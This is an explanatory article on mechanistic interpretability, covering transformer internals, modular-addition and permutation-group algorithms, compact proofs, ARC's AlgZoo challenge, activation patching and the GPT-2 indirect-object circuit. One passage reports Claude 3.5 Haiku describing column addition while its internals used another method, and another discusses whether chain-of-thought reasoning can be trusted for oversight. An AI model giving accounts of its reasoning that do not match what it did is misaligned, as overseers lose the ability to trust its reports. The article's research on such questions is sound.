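# How far mechanistic interpretability can identify the algorithms inside frontier language models

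## What does it mean to say that a language model implements an algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network carries out by studying its internals. Its main subject today is the large language model, a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Engineers write the code that trains such a model, but not the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well, and whatever method the model has for translating a sentence or adding two numbers is encoded in those weights. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its Claude models do most of the things they do.

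Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often describe their work as reverse engineering. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison assumes that a model contains something like source code. *Zoom In* (2020), an early essay on image-recognition networks, had already claimed that studying the connections between neurons reveals "meaningful algorithms" in the weights. Researchers still dispute how far this holds for the largest language models, and part of the dispute is over what calling something an "algorithm" implies.

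*We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. An algorithm in this sense includes the steps that compute a function and the values passed between them, not just the function itself. The sum 36 + 59 illustrates the difference.

### Inside a transformer

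Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the input is "36+59=" and each number and each sign is one token. A forward pass is one run of the network from this input to a prediction of the next token. If the prediction is correct, "95" is the most probable next token.

Each token position starts with a vector (a list of numbers) that the network looks up for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

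$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP neurons add. The stream itself does no processing. So the vector that comes out at the top is just the starting vector plus everything the layers have written into it along the way, which is convenient for anyone who wants to ask what a given part contributed. At the last position, here the "=", the network multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

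Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, forms the weighted sum

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of positions to draw on (the weights $A_{ij}$) is separate from the choice of what to copy (the two matrices). In the sum, a head might copy to the "=" position the information that the first number was 36. Without attention heads the "=" position would contain nothing about either number.

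MLP neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. For example, once the two numbers being added have reached the "=" position, a neuron might become active only when one ends in 6 and the other in 9. It would then raise the scores of answers ending in 5. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

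### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents. One example is "the first number ends in 6". For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues give the examples "animal" and "pet". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the model's activations (the numbers inside it during a forward pass). If features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are present with strengths $x_{f_1}$ and $x_{f_2}$, the activation vector is $x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2}$, where each $W$ is that feature's direction. This notation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They say they found no satisfactory definition of "feature" and used working definitions instead.

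Most features don't have a neuron to themselves. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Nobody can work out a model's program by labeling such neurons one by one.

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a tiny artificial network with five features and only two dimensions to hold them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network packed in more than two, at the price of some interference between them. (Whether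 large language models do the same is a separate argument.)

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. In the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", one attention head records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer reads that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

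### Three ways to reach 95

At least three procedures turn 36 and 59 into 95.

| Procedure | Steps | Intermediate values |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Units sum 15, carry 1, tens digit 9 |
| Table of memorised answers | Find the entry for the pair (36, 59) and read off 95 | None between the pair and the answer |
| Rough estimate with exact last digit | The total is somewhere near 92; numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5; take the number near 92 that ends in 5 | Approximate total 92, last digit 5 |

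If an estimate of the sum is off by less than 5, combining it with the correct last digit is as exact as column addition and requires no carrying. Only one number within that range of the estimate has the right last digit.

Column addition, a table of two-digit sums, and a method that uses an estimate of the sum all give the same answer for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, if carried out correctly. The model's correct answers on these pairs therefore can't show which procedure it uses. Its mistakes help only a little, because different procedures can produce the same one. If the model answers 85 when the sum is 95, it could have dropped the carry in column addition or made an estimate that was ten too low. Testing the model on four-digit numbers also helps, because the table has no entries for them. But success rules out only the table, and failure rules out only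 versions of the other two procedures that work for numbers of any length.

Psychologists have long had to work with this kind of evidence, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue for applying psychologists' methods to language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that counted the letters one at a time would not show this gap, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-4 wasn't using one, though it doesn't reveal what GPT-4 was doing instead.

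A language model's account of how it solved a problem may not match the algorithm it used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a test in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had arrived at 95. The model described column addition, including carrying the 1, but the features the researchers traced inside it pointed to a different method. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by another route. Nothing in training forces the description and the method to agree. They may still agree in some cases, but identifying those cases requires evidence from inside the model.

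That evidence can be hard to find. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines what a model's written reasoning reveals about the influence of an authority cue. Even if the reasoning mentions the cue, the cue may not have acted in the way described. To find where the cue took effect, the researchers ran seven tests that copied internal activity from one run of the model into another. None of the tests found a stable target. The tests may have been too weak, but without a stable target, the researchers could not check the written account against the model's internal activity.

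### Four kinds of claim

So the evidence has to come from inside the model, but the terms for describing it are imprecise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that words like "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. Researchers tend to conflate four claims in particular.

**Localisation** is the claim that a behaviour depends on certain components. Suppose a researcher removes one attention head's contribution and the model stops answering 95. This shows that the head matters, but not what it does. It might copy the digits of 36 to the "=" position, which all three procedures need, or it might only help the model recognise the plus sign. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, the experiment supports the claim that this intervention changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not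 the claim that the researcher has found *the* mechanism.

**Representation** is the claim that certain information is present in the model's activations. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off those activations. Suppose a probe detects, at the "=" position, whether a sum involves a carry. This does not show that the model does column addition, because the carry follows from the last digits of the two numbers, and a flexible enough probe could compute it from any activations that contain those digits. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field's methods, warns more generally that a probe may learn the task instead of uncovering what the model represents, and that high accuracy does not establish that the model uses the information.

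**A circuit claim** goes further than listing the important parts and states how they interact to produce the behaviour. For 36 + 59, it might say that two heads bring the last digits to the "=" position, neurons in a later layer combine them, and the output of those neurons raises the score of "95". More than one procedure could still fit this description, because the neurons that combine 6 and 9 could be producing 15, including the carry, or only "ends in 5".

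An **algorithm claim** specifies which quantity each part of the model holds at each step, and the rule that leads from one quantity to the next. It can be wrong in more ways than the other kinds of claim. For example, if a model uses column addition to add 36 and 59, something inside it must represent the carried 1, and changing that 1 to a 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85. A model that looked up the answer in a memorised table would have no carry to change.

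*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly distinguishes "semantic interpretation", which studies what a model represents, from "algorithmic interpretation", which studies what the model does with those representations. Eberle and colleagues judge that most results so far fall short of algorithmic interpretation. Researchers have described many attention heads, representations and circuits, but the findings are fragmented, and the field lacks a theory of how these pieces combine into algorithms.

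Anyone claiming that a model implements an algorithm, even with good evidence, has to decide which steps count as basic. Column addition treats 6 + 9 = 15 as a single step, and most people have memorised that sum, so the algorithm itself contains a small set of memorised answers. The model may also use a procedure that nobody has considered, so ruling out two of the three procedures in the table would not prove the third. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned a form of addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

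Much of this has a precedent in neuroscience. In 1982 David Marr proposed that one can study any information-processing system at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register (the University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, give the example). The computational level describes the function the machine computes, which is addition, and the laws of addition, such as that the order of the items makes no difference to the total. The algorithmic level describes how the machine adds, starting with the least significant digits and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the wires and transistors. The three routes to 95 are identical at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic one. A language model's heads and neurons belong to the implementation level. Ku and colleagues accordingly place circuits and most of the field's tools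 there, and one can learn a lot about a model at that level without knowing its algorithm.

### Frontier models and closed weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. The label goes out of date quickly, and people apply it generously. Lindsey and colleagues call Claude 3.5 Haiku a frontier model, although it was Anthropic's lightweight production model and came out in October 2024. A claim about "frontier models" is of little use unless the reader knows which model it concerns and how that model compared with the best of its day.

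The companies that build frontier models usually keep the weights private, which limits who can check how a model computes its answers. A researcher needs access to the inside of the forward pass to read a model's activations, or to change a carried 1 to a 0 and see whether the answer changes. Ku and colleagues note that outsiders can study only the behaviour of many leading systems. For 36 + 59, outsiders can see the answer, 95, and the model's explanation that it carried the 1, but neither shows which procedure the model used.

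Lindsey and colleagues could examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku because they did the work at Anthropic. Outside groups can fairly test the same methods on models with public weights, but those models may add numbers differently, so the results cannot confirm or refute what the Anthropic team reported about Claude. Many academic groups study much smaller networks, such as GPT-2 small or toy transformers, because frontier models are so large and complex that they are hard to analyse.

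## What does a complete identification look like in a small model?

In a small enough network, researchers can check nearly every step of a claimed algorithm. The standard example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and it predicts the sum at the "=" position.

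There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump that researchers call "grokking". To get those pairs right, the network must have learned a general method.

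### Addition as rotation

The method works with angles. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and place the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$. The vectors that the network looks up for $a$ and $b$ contain the coordinates of these points, $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$, for a handful of values of $k$. The attention heads and MLP neurons then combine the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, the identities are

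$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

This gives the point at the angle $\alpha+\beta$, which is the angle for $a+b$. The wrapping takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number turns its point through $k$ full circles. Finally, for each candidate answer $c$, the network computes

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

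and adds up the results for the different values of $k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. For 10 + 3, the identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

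With 113 numbers on the circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998 if the network used only $k=1$, almost as high as the correct answer's score of 1. The network instead uses five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found these quantities in the weights and activations. The matrix that turns neuron activity into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. They measured the activity along each direction. For the frequency-14 cosine, the two largest terms were $44.6\cos(w_{14}a)\cos(w_{14}b)$ and $-43.6\sin(w_{14}a)\sin(w_{14}b)$, and their sum is very nearly the first identity multiplied by 44.

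They also replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct answers. A network that gives all 113 possible answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
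| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Delete the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed the network's performance, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only what the formulas describe slightly improved performance, which suggests that the leftover parts weren't running a second method. The account is approximate, since the other 79 neurons fit a single-frequency formula less well and the five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the scores. But it covers every step from the inputs to the scores, as a claim to have identified an algorithm should.

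### A second algorithm for the same task

Similar networks can learn a different method of modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and named the rotation method the Clock. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the values it copies by weights that also depend on the input. They also trained a version with constant attention weights. It too placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy, but it used a different procedure, which they named the Pizza.

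The Pizza starts by averaging the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, which is half of 30°, the angle of the correct answer. The midpoint between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. So the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for that, since they ignore the difference between opposite sides, and MLP neurons compute them easily. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ then doubles the angle. The resulting score for candidate $c$ is

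$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 all fall on the centre, though the three sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not nearly opposite on another.

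Both networks gave the right answer every time, so Zhong and colleagues used two other measurements to tell them apart:

- **Dependence on the difference.** In the Pizza, the score of the correct answer varies with $a-b$, and in the Clock it shouldn't. On a scale where 0 means that the difference accounts for all the variation and 1 means that it accounts for none, the Pizza network measured 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.
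- **Symmetry between the inputs.** The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so a small change to either one has the same effect on a score. In the Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The average similarity of the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

They also isolated single circles in the Pizza network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula, which was wrong, still explained about 75%. Someone who had considered only the Clock formula might have mistaken that for a decent fit with some noise.

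When the researchers gradually raised the strength of attention from zero, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Some networks near the boundary may have combined the two. Most of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing their algorithms to future work.

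A network can also seem to lack a simple algorithm because researchers analyse it in the wrong coordinates. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a mix of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reanalysed the problem with a version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication and found only a few frequencies. The network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is $3^5$, which is 5.

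### Two explanations of one network

The Clock and the Pizza were algorithms used by two different networks. In the next case, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task but disagreed about which algorithm it used. The network takes two permutations of five objects, $a$ and $b$, and is trained to output their combination, $ab$. There are 120 such permutations, and doing one after another always gives the same result as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group. The numbers modulo 113 under addition are another example.

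In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Group theory provides ways to assign each permutation $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest when $c = ab$. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

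The researchers had good evidence. Two of the possible families of matrices accounted for 85% of the variance in the network's scores. When they deleted the part of the neurons' activity that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the main family, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points used different families, and concluded that reverse engineering one network isn't enough to understand the others.

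Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are 1 and −1. Instead, they found neurons that sort permutations into classes called cosets. One class might contain every permutation that puts object 1 in position 5. A neuron adds a number that depends on the class of $a$ to another that depends on the class of $b$, and the two numbers cancel when the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain position. The network can therefore rule out that placement if the neuron is active. The 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

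The coset account also explained most of the evidence for the matrix account, because the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the trace. Stander and colleagues then ran their own experiments on 128 networks. They predicted that reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions would not hurt accuracy and that reversing only one would destroy it. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with one reversed. Replacing the neurons' usual nonlinear function with an absolute value lowered the loss, which they said the matrix account doesn't predict.

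Both teams had intervened on the network, and each had seen what it expected. The network had only one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians understand its task thoroughly.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Researchers can compare rival explanations of a network by what each lets them prove about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea on transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

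Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about how the network works. Where the explanation leaves something out, the researcher must assume the worst case. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

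| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees are averages over 151 networks. They get weaker as the proofs get shorter because the explanation only approximately describes the weights. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

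Even within a single layer, Gross and colleagues also ran into a difficulty that bears on larger models. Simplifying each of the head's weight matrices leaves a small error that looks like noise. In practice these errors hardly accumulate, but the researchers had no short explanation of why not. When they assumed the errors combine in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless.

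Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to the permutation dispute. They first found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices in the main family shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, just as the permutations shuffle the five objects. There is a neuron, or a few acting as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, and together they give candidate $c$ the score

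$$-\sum_{u,v} u^\top \rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v \;\mathrm{ReLU}[p^\top(u-v)]$$

Here $u$ and $v$ run over the five vectors, $p$ is a fixed vector, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The expression penalizes wrong answers. If $c$ is the correct answer, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ is the permutation that changes nothing, so every vector stays in place, and the terms with $u = v$ add no penalty. If $c$ is wrong, the matrix moves some vectors onto others, and some of those moves add a penalty.

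The input a neuron receives from a permutation depends only on where the permutation sends one of the vectors, so it is the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. It is also a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. But Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the coset account was consistent with many choices of weights, some of which would perform badly.

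To test each account, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows it exactly and calculated the margin by which its correct answers outscore the alternatives. They then bounded how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin for an input is larger than that bound, the real network is proved to answer that input correctly. Across 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input.

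For about half of the networks, however, proofs based on the new account also gave no guarantee. Many of these networks turned out not to fit the account, because either the vector $p$ varied between neurons or some of the pairs were missing. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained, and they discovered this through the failed proofs. They don't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, since some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

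They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that cannot work the way the coset account describes, and got results in the same direction as the original ones. The original results are therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although the experiments could have refuted it.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32, and a substantial effort to understand one with 432 has not succeeded. ARC started with such small networks because language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand these.

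ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden values $h$ after each:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t)$$

After the last number, the network multiplies the hidden values by a third matrix to get a score for each position.

ARC defines explaining such a network as estimating its loss, or in practice its accuracy, by reasoning from the weights instead of running the network on sample inputs. An estimate passes ARC's practical test if it comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC also has a stricter standard, "full understanding", which it measures in bits of surprise. Each check on the weights that could have gone either way adds one bit, and any surprise that remains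 about the accuracy is added to the total. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Listing every case separately fails this standard in deeper networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so its only task is to identify the smaller one. The difference between its two scores is always $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful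 of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The checks use about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the optimisation involved.

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its method roughly matched sampling.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent one, and others compute the maximum with one particular number left out. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that they couldn't simplify. They also couldn't match most of its neurons to those in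 their own design, so they didn't know whether it uses the same algorithm.

Meeting ARC's standard takes more than identifying a network's algorithm. A researcher could correctly describe the procedure and still be unable to calculate how often it fails. But the description of the 432-parameter network is itself incomplete. ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success on most of ARC's larger networks a major breakthrough.

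Several readers attempted the challenge in replies to the announcement. One found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a simple function of the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another reported that deleting almost any neuron badly hurt the network's accuracy. A third described the hidden values as moving along a spiral whose phase encodes the position of the answer, with a small correction for whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. None of these replies included the accuracy estimate ARC had asked for.

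## How do researchers test whether a model uses a particular algorithm?

Researchers who think they know which algorithm a language model uses have to test the idea by experiment, because they can't run the model on every possible input or write out each of its steps as a simple formula. These experiments range from weak ones, which show only that some information is present inside the model, to strong ones, which test a whole explanation at once.

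### Probes

Probes are the weakest test, because the model may never use the information they read from its activations. They may also detect the wrong property. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a probe that correctly labels 95% of the nouns in a text may have picked up only a property that correlates with being a noun, such as how common the word is.

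Sharkey and colleagues add that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily find a spurious pattern. They recommend using probes only to suggest which parts of a model might matter. To confirm that a part matters, a researcher has to change something inside the model.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest change is ablation, which removes the contribution of one part of the model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience. If damage to a brain region impairs speech, the region is presumably involved in speech.

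The result of an ablation depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed activity. Setting it to zero can break the model for an irrelevant reason, because later layers may rely on the ablated part's usual output. Setting it to its average avoids that problem but still gives later layers an unnaturally constant signal. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) recommends inserting the same part's activity from another, randomly chosen input. Later layers then receive the kind of signal they normally get, but one unrelated to the current input.

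In activation patching, the researcher picks the other input on purpose. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, say "36+59=". The corrupt run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, say "36+51=". The third run repeats one of these but copies in a single part's activity from the other. If the part is an attention head $h$ with output $a_h$, its indirect effect on the answer $y$ is

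$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P\big(y \mid x_{\text{corrupt}},\ a_h \leftarrow a_h(x_{\text{clean}})\big) - P\big(y \mid x_{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

Suppose the model gives "95" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupt run. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupt run raises the probability to 0.47. The head's indirect effect is 0.47 − 0.02 = 0.45. The total effect of changing the prompt is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so restoring this head's output recovers about half of it.

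Researchers who patch in only one direction between the clean and corrupt runs can miss a part of the model that matters. Suppose two heads each carry the last digit of 59, and either one is enough. Corrupting one head in the clean run does no harm, because the other still works, but restoring one in the corrupt run repairs the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one in the clean run breaks the answer, but restoring only one in the corrupt run doesn't repair it.

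Results can be very clear in a small network. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on equations such as "kb = i", in which the letters stood for different things in each sequence. When the answer to the last equation had appeared earlier in the sequence, one attention head had an average indirect effect of 0.91, and none of the other 31 had more than 0.08. So nearly all the relevant information passed through that head, although the number alone isn't enough to tell what the head does with it.

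### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to go from such effects to a full circuit. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. On many such sentences, generated from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable.

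A three-step procedure solves the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find out whether GPT-2 small does this, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces what one head sends to a chosen destination and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement activity came from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the right answer. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

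| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first one and record its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copy to record the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", pick up the record and turn the name movers away from John |
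| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The researchers needed separate evidence for each label. For example, to check whether the three name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name had one of the five highest scores more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

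They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was. The duplicate token and induction heads supply the position. Altering the position in their output did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping the position did less than 8% as much. The experiments thus revealed that the method uses positions, a detail that the three-step description leaves open.

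Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F$ be the average amount by which the right name's score exceeds the wrong one's, $M$ the full model, and $C$ the circuit with every other head set to its average output. They proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's 3.56.
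- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes, but a search for bad cases found a set with a gap of 3.09.
- **Minimality:** every head should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. Each changed the score by at least 1% of the original 3.56.

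The backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. When the researchers removed all three name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A circuit that leaves those heads out can still appear faithful as long as no heads are removed. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, so researchers judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the circuit known to be incomplete.

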